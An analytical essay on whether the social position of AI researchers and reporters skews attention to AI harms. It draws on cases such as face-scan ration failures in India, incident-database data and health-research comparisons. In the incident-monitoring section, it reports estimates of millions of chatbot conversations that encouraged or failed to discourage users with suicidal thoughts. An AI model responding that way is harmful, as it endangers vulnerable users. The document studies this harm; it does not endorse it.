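# How the social position of researchers and reporters shapes which AI harms get studied

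## The claim and where it comes from

Researchers and journalists give some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) more attention than others. They write a great deal about the loss of office jobs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a "steady drumbeat" of articles that forecast a grim future for white-collar work, although the institute thinks AI's effect on overall employment is likely small. Researchers and journalists have written much less, at least outside India, about the face scans that pregnant women in India must pass to collect food rations.

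India's government made the face scans compulsory in July 2025 for a program that feeds pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, interviewed women whose faces no longer matched identity photographs from years earlier. One of them, nine months pregnant and anemic, had gone four months without rations. Nobody has published a count of such cases. Rizwan wrote that the system had locked out nearly half of those eligible by the end of 2025, but the ministry figures behind that statement are inconsistent. They show 27.9 million recipients out of 47.3 million, which is 59%, but both Rizwan and Deccan Herald gave the share as about 52.7%. Some of those who received nothing may have gone without because their village center had no food. By June 2026 the system had still not verified 932,322 people,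 about 2% of those eligible, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all, and the ministry gave no number.

Some critics argue that contrasts like this one arise because researchers, technologists and journalists give most attention to the AI harms they meet in their own lives, and too little to harms that fall on other people. A reporter can easily imagine losing a job to a chatbot but has probably never queued for rations. The contrast illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, because job loss could affect far more people than the scans do and could deserve all the attention it gets.

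### Harm, attention and how attention spreads

An AI harm is damage to people, actual or expected, that an AI system causes or helps to cause. This includes damage that software does together with the rules around it, as happened to some of the women Rizwan met. They lost their rations because a one-time password went to a husband's phone in another city, or because the server was down when they tried to update a photograph. A researcher found Google's face-detection software inside the app. Google replied that the software cannot recognize individuals and that the developers who use it are responsible.

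Attention consists of the research papers, money, staff and news coverage that a harm receives. Whether a harm gets too little attention depends on its magnitude and its tractability. Harm magnitude is how many people a harm affects, how badly and for how long, multiplied by its probability if it lies in the future. Tractability is how much harm a given amount of research or reporting can be expected to prevent. A skew is a lasting gap between the attention a harm gets and the attention its magnitude and tractability would justify. A large harm that nobody knows how to reduce may therefore get little research without any skew.

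Research and reporting influence each other. In May 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that software judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By October, Crawford and Calo (2016) had cited the finding in the journal *Nature* in a call for more research on AI systems already in use. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that researchers use, come from newspaper articles. A harm that no newspaper reports is therefore less likely to be included in the database.

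Communication researchers use the term agenda-setting for the influence of news media on which issues the public and officials think important. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* describes the founding study, in which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked one hundred residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most during the 1968 US presential election. They compared the answers with the local news and found a strong correlation. The correlation didn't show which influenced the other, because editors may print what readers already care about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested whether coverage influences public discussion with an experiment. They recruited 48 mostly small US news outlets and chose at random when groups of them would publish stories on an agreed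 subject. Over the following week, the stories produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts on the wider policy area, equal to about 63% of one day's normal volume. This is good evidence that coverage affects public discussion, though more posts don't necessarily lead to new laws.

The effect also differs between countries. University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) covers 16 nations, where the strength of agenda-setting varied with people's age, education and politics, and with a country's economic development and media freedom. People can also reach officials by other routes, such as the courts. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement sued over the automated system that vets applicants for a poverty grant. The High Court found the system unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, as legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains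 in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

### Position, experience, ideology and interest

Critics often fail to distinguish between several things about a researcher or reporter that could influence their choice of subject. Social position is a person's place in society by class, education, occupation, gender, race, country and language. Lived experience is what a person has been through, as distinct from what they have read or measured. Political ideology is a set of views about how government and society should work. Financial interest is the money someone stands to gain or lose.

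Food assistance in the United States shows how the four can differ. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake (2026) reported for Newsweek that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI tools that look for problems in cases under SNAP, the federal food program with roughly 36 million recipients. A new federal law gives states a motive, since most of those with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The worry is that a flag from one of these tools could delay or end payments to people who qualify.

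If social position decides what a newsroom covers, a staff of salaried graduates will rarely cover this story, because few of their friends, neighbors and usual sources receive food assistance. If lived experience decides, the one reporter who grew up on food stamps will pursue it, despite now having the same salary and degree as the rest of the staff. If ideology decides, outlets on both sides will run the story but disagree about the victim: a left-leaning paper will write about a mother who cannot buy groceries, and a right-leaning one about taxpayers who fund overpayments. If financial interest decides, an outlet or university laboratory with money from the software's vendor will criticize the product less for as long as the money lasts, whoever works there. Blake's article may need none of these explanations. Many of the program's 36 million recipients are potential readers, so the search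 for an audience could be enough to explain it.

Of the four, ideology has visibly shaped news about AI. Allaham and colleagues sorted US articles on the negative effects of AI by the political rating of the outlet. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. But the right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, a difference that topic counts alone would not show.

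### From Crawford to Demsas

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made the best-known early version of the claim in a June 2016 New York Times essay on AI's "white guy problem". She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, were affluent white men, and that for them such AI was perhaps the biggest threat. People already subject to discrimination faced more immediate threats, she argued, including software used in policing and sentencing. Crawford offered the link between the speakers' social position and their fears as a conjecture and did not test it.

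Four months later, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a related argument to scientists in *Nature*. They wrote that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed method of assessing those systems' lasting effects. They blamed companies that do little beyond what rules and bad publicity demand, and a public debate full of thought experiments about robot overlords and runaway trolleys. Their explanation did not involve the social position of researchers. So a reader can accept that researchers neglected deployed systems and still doubt the explanation in the Times essay.

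Jerusalem Demsas, founder of the online magazine The Argument, widened the claim to public debate as a whole in March 2026. In *Shoot the messenger*, published there, she groups journalists, academics, tech workers, nonprofit leaders, influencers and people in politics into a "messenger class". Her examples include opioids, unions and gentrification as well as AI and jobs. She thinks members of this class mostly try to tell the truth but draw on their own lives, friends and social media feeds, and can't easily notice how unusual these are. In *AI discourse is out of touch*, a follow-up from the same spring, she called her critique "less ideological than experiential" and the AI debate "a clean case study" of it.

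The word "experiential" covers more than lived experience here. Demsas distinguishes the messenger class by noting that very few of its members live in high-crime neighborhoods, in rural America or outside rich countries. Those are facts about social position, from which she infers what people have and have not been through. She also points to self-interest, noting that a chatbot that gives free legal and medical advice threatens the messenger class's economic position. Anxiety about AI and jobs could come from experience, social position or self-interest, and her essays do not separate them.

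In *Shoot the messenger*, Demsas proposes the false consensus effect as the mechanism. This is the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's beliefs and experiences. Psychologists first described it in 1977, and a meta-analysis of 115 hypothesis tests found a moderate effect. These studies measure what individuals believe about other people. Demsas extends the result to a whole class and its choice of topics, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

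A more recent form of the claim puts race at the center. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as representative of all humanity. They see the same habit in AI safety, the field that works on aligning, understanding and securing capable AI systems. They argue that its members treat loss of control over a machine as a catastrophe and racial harm as mere bias. They also explain how such a definition could spread. Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers that require them to act, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't require action on racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. These frameworks determine which tests engineers build, and the tests affect which research gets funded and published.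 This process could continue after the people who began it had left.

### The argument in numbered form

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. The attention that researchers and reporters give to AI harms departs from what the magnitude and tractability of those harms would justify.
2. The people who direct this attention differ from the public in social position.
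3. People tend to pursue harms close to their own experience.
4. The departures run in the direction that premises 2 and 3 predict, and other causes, such as funding, access to data, news routines and foresight, do not explain them better.

The conclusion is that social position skews attention to AI harms, and that researchers, editors and funders should correct the skew.

Premise 1 would fail if someone estimated the magnitude of a range of AI harms, allowed for tractability, and found that attention matched magnitude. Such a study would be difficult partly because data is missing. In the case of the Indian rations, the ministry that runs the scans has not said how many people missed meals. Future harms are also hard to estimate because experts dispute how probable they are. Demsas concedes in a footnote that the priorities of the messenger class may be "correct on the merits", and that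 a more representative group might have missed a coming collapse in jobs. The people Crawford criticized could make the same argument about superintelligence.

Premise 2 would be false if surveys of newsrooms, laboratories and conferences found that the people there resemble the public. Hardly anyone expects them to match the public in education, so the test is whether they differ from it in ways relevant to a particular harm. Demsas cites a study of 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, most of which concerned personal matters such as health and translation rather than work. The study suggests that many people use AI in a different setting from the one journalists write about. However, the researchers paid gig workers for their chat histories, and these workers may not be typical users. Data on how people use a chatbot also does not show how AI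 harms them.

The best evidence on premise 3 would come from following the same people over time. It would count against the premise if reporters and researchers kept to their old subjects after a harm had touched their own lives, or if those with experience of a harm studied it no more often than their colleagues. Investigations of software that scores criminal defendants or scans women for rations look like counterexamples, since few reporters have stood trial or depended on rations. One reader of *Shoot the messenger* asked in the comments for more such cases and how they came about. It would take many of them to refute a tendency. But some researchers say that their background does affect their priorities. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a paper on involving users in decisions about AI values, reports that most of the research team identify as White Europeans and that this shapes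 how they prioritize values such as reliability, privacy and safety. That statement cannot show what a different team would have chosen.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. Its first half would be false if harms to professionals were neglected as often as harms to poorer or more distant people. Demsas expects comfortable professionals to exaggerate a danger they feel in their own working lives, whereas Crawford expected them to exaggerate one that nobody has ever experienced, because they faced so few present dangers. A theory that can explain attention to near and remote harms equally well rules out very little, unless its defenders say beforehand which result would count against it. Silva and Oduro do this for each of the three expectations they test. For instance, they expected research on race to stay out of the conferences where safety papers appear, and wrote that they would be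 wrong if it grew there alongside safety research.

The second half concerns rival causes. A good test would compare researchers with similar backgrounds and different funders, then researchers with the same funder and different backgrounds. If their research topics differed in the first comparison but not the second, funding would be the better explanation. Company frameworks like those Silva and Oduro describe need the same scrutiny, since a laboratory could replace its whole staff, keep its framework and continue supporting the same research.

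Even if all four premises hold, the call for correction needs further support. A critic may object that the origin of a concern is no reason to discount it. Defenders of standpoint theory, which holds that social position affects what people can know, would have their own answer. Another question is whether attention to one harm reduces attention to others. Demsas argues that "agenda-setting is zero-sum" because officials, charities and businesses have limited time, so too much coverage of one problem leaves less for the rest. But if total attention to AI harms can grow, a neglected harm could gain papers and headlines without taking any from job loss or superintelligence. Researchers could test this by following several AI harms through a surge of news about one of them and measuring whether the others lost coverage.

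## When attention is out of proportion to harm

A critic who says attention is skewed needs to know how much attention each harm ought to get. That requires estimating how large each harm is, how easily it can be reduced, and how quickly extra effort stops helping.

### Measuring magnitude

Harm magnitude is a product of four numbers:

magnitude = people affected × severity × duration × probability

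A harm that has already happened has a probability of 1. The number of people it affected and how long it lasted are facts that someone could in principle look up. Its severity is a judgment, and the ranking of harms can depend on that judgment.

Suppose faulty software locks 1.2 million people out of a payment account for a month, while false face matches put 1,000 people in jail for a year. The lockouts add up to 1.2 million person-months and the jailings to 12,000. If a month in jail is 50 times as bad as a month without the account, the lockouts do twice as much harm as the jailings. At 100 times, the harms are equal, and at 200 times, the jailings do twice as much. Two people who agree on every fact about the software can still disagree about which problem is bigger if they differ on how much worse jail is.

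Health researchers have published severity weights for many diseases and injuries, based partly on surveys of the public. AI harms have no comparably settled weights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares frameworks for reporting AI incidents and finds that all of them try to quantify severity, but along different dimensions. One, for example, also includes how often a harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. The paper lists how to count incidents as another open problem, since one model can harm many people across many separate deployments. A tally could count a chatbot that misleads a million users as one incident, the same as a single robotaxi collision.

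Some harms are hard to put on a common scale. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types: demeaning portrayals of social groups, unfair distribution of resources, products that work worse for some groups, harm between people, and damage to society as a whole. The paper cautions that any such classification draws action to some issues over others. Severity weights have the same weakness. A panel whose members have never feared arrest might set the weight for jail too low, and the weights would then contain the bias that critics want to use them to measure. Researchers can reduce this problem by ranking harms under several sets of weights and alleging skewed attention only where it appears under every plausible set.

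### Dividing a fixed budget

Let xᵢ be the effort put into reducing harm i, and let aᵢ be the harm's magnitude multiplied by its tractability. Early work on a problem tends to find the easy fixes, and later work finds less. A simple model of this is that the benefit of the effort is aᵢ·log(xᵢ), so each doubling of effort prevents the same additional amount of harm.

The benefit of one more unit of effort on harm i is then about aᵢ/xᵢ, the slope of the curve. If this figure is higher for one harm than for another, moving effort toward the harm with the higher figure prevents more harm in total. Such moves stop helping only when aᵢ/xᵢ has the same value for every harm. Call that value λ, so that xᵢ = aᵢ/λ. The efforts must add up to the whole budget B, which makes λ equal to the sum of all the aᵢ divided by B. Therefore:

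xᵢ = B × aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The best share for each harm is proportional to aᵢ. Take two harms with magnitudes of 80 and 20 and tractabilities of 1 and 4. Both have an aᵢ of 80 (80 × 1 and 20 × 4), so each should get half the budget, although one is four times as large as the other. A funder who instead divided 100 units by magnitude, 80 to 20, would be neglecting the smaller harm, because the next unit would do 80/20 = 4 units of good there and 80/80 = 1 on the larger harm.

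This result depends on the logarithm. Suppose instead that the benefit is aᵢ·√xᵢ, so that returns diminish more slowly and four times the effort prevents twice the harm. The slope is now aᵢ/(2√xᵢ). Setting it equal to λ for every harm gives xᵢ = aᵢ²/(4λ²), so the best shares are proportional to aᵢ². With magnitudes of 80 and 20 and equal tractability, the larger harm should get 16 times as much effort as the smaller one. More generally, if benefit grows with xᵢ raised to a power p between 0 and 1, the best shares are proportional to aᵢ raised to the power 1/(1 − p), so the largest problem's share grows as p approaches 1.

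| Magnitudes | Tractabilities | Benefit grows with | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 1 and 4 | logarithm of effort | 1 to 1 |
| 80 and 20 | equal | logarithm of effort | 4 to 1 |
| 80 and 20 | equal | cube root of effort | 8 to 1 |
| 80 and 20 | equal | square root of effort | 16 to 1 |

It is therefore not enough for a critic to find sixteen papers on one harm for every paper on another when the first harm is only four times as large. To show a skew, the critic must also show that returns to research diminish quickly, which is difficult to measure because one paper in a hundred may do most of the good. The logarithm also makes the first bit of effort on any harm infinitely valuable, so the formula assigns some research to every harm, even one so small or intractable that the right amount is none.

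The xᵢ in these formulas is the effort of everyone who works on a harm, whatever their field. Suppose voice-cloning fraud and biased hiring software have the same aᵢ, and the world has 100 units of effort for the two, so each should get 50. If banks, telephone companies and the police already put 40 units into fraud, AI researchers with the remaining 60 should spend 10 on fraud and 50 on hiring. Total effort is then equal, but someone who counted papers at AI conferences would find five on hiring for every one on fraud, and might conclude that researchers don't care about fraud victims. The example assumes that a bank's work can replace a researcher's. Where it can't, because only people with access to the model can fix the fault, the conference count is more informative.

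### Two comparisons from health

Researchers have compared attention with harm most thoroughly for causes of death, because governments count deaths whether or not reporters write about them. In 2018 Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues compared US death records with Google searches and with articles in The Guardian and The New York Times. According to Nieman Lab (2019), heart disease and kidney disease each had a share of news coverage about a tenth the size of their share of deaths. Homicide's share of coverage was about 31 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was about 3,900 times.

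Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeated the exercise with deaths in 2023 and articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News. It covered 15 causes that account for 76% of US deaths. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In The New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

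The terrorism figure is less solid than the others. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and with so few deaths the ratio is very unstable. If 32 people had died, the same coverage would have produced half the ratio. Acisu (2025), in the methodology for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, also notes that the search counted articles on terrorism in conflicts, while the death count covered only the United States. Reports on the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 would therefore add to the coverage but not to the death count. The neglect of chronic disease doesn't depend on these choices, and it also appeared when Acisu searched more than 200 US news sources.

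These results show that news coverage can be far out of proportion to harm for years. They give less support to the idea that social position is the cause. Reporters and their parents get heart disease and cancer, yet the news neglects both. Our World in Data offers a simpler explanation, which is that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day. The three outlets also divided their coverage in much the same way despite their different politics. Distance may still matter for other diseases. Acisu compared the coverage with global deaths and found almost no coverage of malaria and tuberculosis, which kill mostly outside the United States.

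News coverage should not aim to match the number of deaths from each cause. Our World in Data's team concede that a newspaper that constantly covered kidney failure would soon go out of business, and that their own publications don't match the scale of the world's problems either. A thousandth article on heart disease may also do little to prevent it, because most readers already know not to smoke.

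Funding for health research is a closer parallel to AI research than news is. Health researchers often measure a disease's burden in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Spending by the US National Institutes of Health has followed this burden only loosely. AIDS has received more than its burden would predict, and depression less.

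It is hard to say how much of that gap was a mistake. AIDS is infectious, so early spending can prevent future cases, which measures of current burden don't count, and the research produced effective drugs. Supporters of the AIDS budget could argue that the disease's tractability justified the money. Patients with AIDS also campaigned for the research, which would make this a case where lived experience drew attention to a harm with good results. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to estimate how tractable each disease is, which a comparison of funding with burden doesn't show.

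### Why incident databases can't settle the matter

AI harms have no equivalent of the death certificate. The closest substitutes are public databases of incidents, which depend on the news. The largest belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models go through about 1,000 AI-related events daily and keep those that are incidents, meaning they caused actual harm, or hazards, meaning they could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD gives two different averages for the number kept each day, 10 and 30. It acknowledges that the events it records are probably only a subset of the world's AI incidents and hazards.

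Comparing news coverage with the monitor is a circular test of premise 1, because the monitor's cases come from news reports. If no newspaper had written about the Indian women who lost their rations after a failed face scan, the monitor would contain no such cases, and the comparison would find no neglect. The databases can show that a kind of harm exists and how coverage differs between harms that reporters have found, but not which harms all the reporters missed.

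Research on AI news can repeat the gaps in earlier reporting. Allaham and colleagues collected articles for their study of AI coverage using 31 search terms from The New York Times and nine more from articles in the AI Incident Database. They would have had more trouble finding news about an AI system that neither source had described in those terms.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, but most of its material is journalism too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the media prefer surprising or controversial cases, that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the database, and that almost all of these come from reports in English. The number of articles filed under an incident is a poor guide to how much coverage it got, because often a single prolific volunteer collects them. One volunteer described stopping when new articles added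 nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

A single editor can also affect which incidents get recorded. Between May and July 2026 the database added 148 incidents, at least 15 of them concerning Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake videos around the country's election led him to read the local press and work backward through earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. He warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such incidents occur in Kosovo. It does suggest that similar searches in other small countries would find more unrecorded cases, which gives some support to premise 1, but it doesn't indicate how many.

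The same doubt applies to geography in general. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents by country in AIAAIC, another public repository, and found that 46.9% were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. Americans may suffer more AI harm because they use more AI. The United States may also have more reporters writing in English about such harm, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects using the repository.

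Some kinds of harm are unlikely to enter any of these collections. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that gradual harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event. It also found no record in which a child gave their own account, because the account always came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

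Raw counts are just as unreliable for measuring trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how people report more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer as AI becomes routine. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that a count depends on how willing people are to report, how much they use AI, and how much harm occurs per use. They tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them.

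The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had eight and 77, but once the team removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The team also made a separate estimate from company figures. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published rates of undesired replies for several models. The team scaled these figures up to all chatbots and estimated about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, very few of which would have ended in a death. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third.

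The estimate rests on strong assumptions, mainly that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's and get similar replies. The true numbers could easily be half or double. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be hundreds of thousands of conversations, compared with a dozen database entries. An analyst who relied on the entries would also have missed that harm per conversation was falling while total harm rose.

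Company disclosures could in principle provide a record that doesn't depend on news coverage. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using the reports that companies listed in the United States must file for investors. They pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor, and found 1,901 for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a car that crashes or a chatbot that gives false information. They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or lost traffic for independent media. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

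Investors want to know what could cost the company money, so the filings are most complete for harms that lead to lawsuits, recalls or lost sales. Because of this bias, adding them to a news-based database would provide little information about harms to people who can't sue. Better evidence would come from court files, benefit agencies' records of wrongly stopped payments, platforms' internal data and representative surveys of people's own experiences.

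### What the OECD's trend data can show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Each theme's share of coverage either rises, falls or comes and goes. These patterns are useful evidence of how reporters' attention moves from one AI harm to another. If coverage of a theme rose just as reporters began to encounter that harm at work, the data could help to test premise 3.

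However, a theme's share of reports can fall even when reporters write about it more often. If it goes from 50 reports out of 200 to 60 out of 400, its share falls from 25% to 15%. Similarly, the OECD says on its *AIM* page that incidents across its whole collection seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A declining share could mean that a harm has become rarer, that editors have grown tired of it or that something else has grown faster, and the trend data don't show which. The OECD itself calls the monitor a "media discourse monitor", which is a fair description of what it measures.

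### Harms that have not happened yet

Even a complete record cannot settle the magnitude of a future harm, because that depends on how likely the harm is. An AI-assisted disaster that would kill ten million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths if its probability is 1 in 100,000, and 100,000 deaths if its probability is 1 in 100. If all other AI harms together are as bad as 10,000 deaths and everything is equally tractable, the disaster deserves about 1% of total effort under the logarithmic formula at the low probability and about 91% at the high one. Informed people can disagree by this much, as they do in the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction.

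Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify a trend when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat that as a finding in its own right. This is sensible for a monitoring report. A funder can't abstain in the same way, because it has to allocate its money, and leaving out every harm with an uncertain probability would amount to treating those probabilities as zero.

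A critic can still make some use of the formula by working backward from a share of effort to the probability that would justify it. In the example, giving half of all effort to the disaster makes sense if its probability is 1 in 1,000, since the expected toll is then 10,000 deaths, the same as for everything else. Someone who thinks half is too much must argue that the probability is lower, that research would do less to reduce it, or that the other harms are worse than estimated.

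## Who researches and reports, and whether it affects what they choose

A head count can test Premise 2, that the people who direct attention to AI harms differ from the public in social position. It is not enough to test Premise 3, that people tend to pursue harms close to their own experience, because a researcher's choice of topic also depends on money, training and colleagues. Most of the good evidence on Premise 3 comes from medicine, patents and the history of universities, not from AI.

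### The make-up of the professions

*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) covers all 103,094 people who wrote the machine learning papers posted to a widely used preprint server up to September 2020. Software estimated each person's gender and race from their name. Among the 96% who had written nothing on computers and society, it estimated that 79% were men, and that about 50% were white, 37% Asian, 8% Hispanic and 6% Black. The gender estimate is more reliable than the racial ones, which are rough because the software confuses Hispanic names with southern European ones and applies American categories to people from all over the world.

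AI safety appears to be even more male. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers online. These researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Roughly nine men answered for every woman, but respondents chose to take part, so the true ratio could be different.

The best-known figure for AI ethics describes the people studied and doesn't show where the researchers come from. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined how far papers at the field's leading conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, rely on participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. Of 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, 128 had human participants whose country the team could identify. Of those 128, 84% used only Western participants and 63% used only Americans.

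Convenience may explain much of the result. Americans made up 93.6% of the participants partly because researchers kept reusing a few large American datasets. The team counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, so 1,000 German loan applicants whose data appeared in 13 papers counted as 13,000 participants. A researcher in Lagos testing a new fairness method has good reason to use the same American data as one in Boston, since it is free and makes the results comparable. The team also compared the conference with a larger one on human-computer interaction, which relied less on Western participants. Neither the countries where authors worked nor the type of dataset explained the difference.

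Later studies do count authors. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that a consistent majority of first authors worked in the Global North, and that most papers naming a place in their title or abstract named one there too. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analyzed 692 publications on AI bias in five areas. The United States led in all five, by the widest margin in general fairness research, which supplies the definitions and tests that the applied areas use.

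*NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) lets readers compare the locations of language AI researchers who study bias, fairness or ethics with the locations of those who study 12 other topics, such as machine translation and speech recognition.

| Continent of employer | Bias, fairness and ethics | Other language-AI topics | World population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.7% | 0.2% | 19% |
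| Asia | 10% | 26.5% | 59% |
| Europe | 39.3% | 33% | 9% |
| North America | 48% | 40.3% | 7% |
| Oceania | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| South America | 0% | 0% | 5% |

About 87% of the people who study unfairness work in Europe or North America, compared with 73% for the other topics. A fair number of them are women, who make up 40% of the researchers on bias, 34% on ethics and 30% on fairness. The percentages for single topics are all multiples of two, which would fit samples of about 50 people, so small differences mean little. The regional figures are based on where a researcher's employer is located, so someone who grew up in Dhaka and works in Seattle counts as North American, although she may know a good deal about harm in Bangladesh.

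American journalists resemble the public more closely in gender than in race or education. When the Pew Research Center surveyed almost 12,000 of them in 2022, 46% were women. But 76% were white, compared with fewer than 60% of Americans. A separate survey that year by Lars Willnat, David Weaver and Cleveland Wilhoit found that 96% of US journalists were college graduates, compared with fewer than 40% of American adults. In Britain, the National Council for the Training of Journalists estimated that 80% of journalists in 2021 came from families where the main earner had a job in the higher occupational classes, compared with 42% of all workers.

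Surveys of AI researchers seldom cover class, but patent records offer some indirect evidence. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. The gap is smaller in Finland. In *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023) found that 26% of inventors there came from the richest fifth of families, only slightly more than the 20% that equal chances would produce.

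Premise 2 therefore holds, though the two professions differ from the public in different ways. Most machine learning researchers are men, which is not true of American journalists. Both groups are highly educated, live in rich countries, and often had comfortable upbringings. These are the differences from the public that matter for a harm like a failed face scan at an Indian ration center, but studies of topic choice have examined them least because most of those studies are about gender.

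### Five mechanisms

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. A white colleague could have used it for years without noticing a problem. Buolamwini noticed the fault because it affected her, and people don't need any special concern for others to notice faults that affect them.

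Position could also affect a researcher's choice through the people she knows. The white colleague might hear about the mask over lunch and start testing the software himself. Or he might act out of sympathy, having read about the fault long ago but cared about it only when it affected a friend. Self-selection works earlier in a career, when a student who is already angry about discrimination chooses a doctorate in fairness over one in robotics. The false consensus effect would lead people to misjudge how common their own problem is. The Argument cites research in which the effect persisted after psychologists warned people about it, and a 2021 study in which social media use strengthened it.

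These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If noticing and acquaintance matter most, researchers will change topics when the people around them change, even though their own identity stays the same. If self-selection matters most, existing staff will keep their topics, and the overall mix of topics will change only as people join and leave. False consensus is an error about facts, so a good statistic should reduce it. A reporter who thinks most workers use chatbots all day can look up how many do. The same statistic would have little effect on a reporter who already knows the number but feels more sympathy for people like herself.

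### Evidence from universities, patents and grants

The strongest test, which gives good causal evidence, comes from American universities that once admitted only men. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2025) studied 76 of them that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. Because the universities switched in different years, Truffa and Wong could compare changes in research at those that had just admitted women with changes at others over the same period. This separates the effect of the women's arrival from that of the women's movement, which influenced every campus. Administrators switched mainly because applications and student quality were falling, so the timing had little to do with what professors wanted to study.

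Three to six years after they began admitting women, the universities were publishing 44% more papers on gender-related topics, mostly on female subjects or differences between the sexes. Truffa and Wong (2024) show in a working paper that men did much of this work. Men made up 88% of the researchers at the start, and changes in the faculty's gender mix explain only 6% of the increase. Researchers who were at a university before it admitted women published 57% more gender-related papers per year afterward.

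Self-selection can't account for that, because these professors had chosen their careers long before. They may have learned from the new students in class, and course catalogs do show more classes on gender after the switch. Some professors also began to write with female colleagues. But the evidence from psychology suggests a more mundane cause. Psychologists often use undergraduates as experimental subjects, and the increase in that field was concentrated in experiments. A professor whose subjects now included women could compare the sexes with almost no extra effort, whether or not he had become more interested in women's lives. In premise 4, access to data is an alternative explanation to social position, and here both changed at the same time.

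Seventy-nine additional female students led to about one more gender-related paper a year. Truffa and Wong calculate that the growth in the number of female undergraduates explains 19% of the rise in such research between 1960 and 2015, so most of the rise had other causes.

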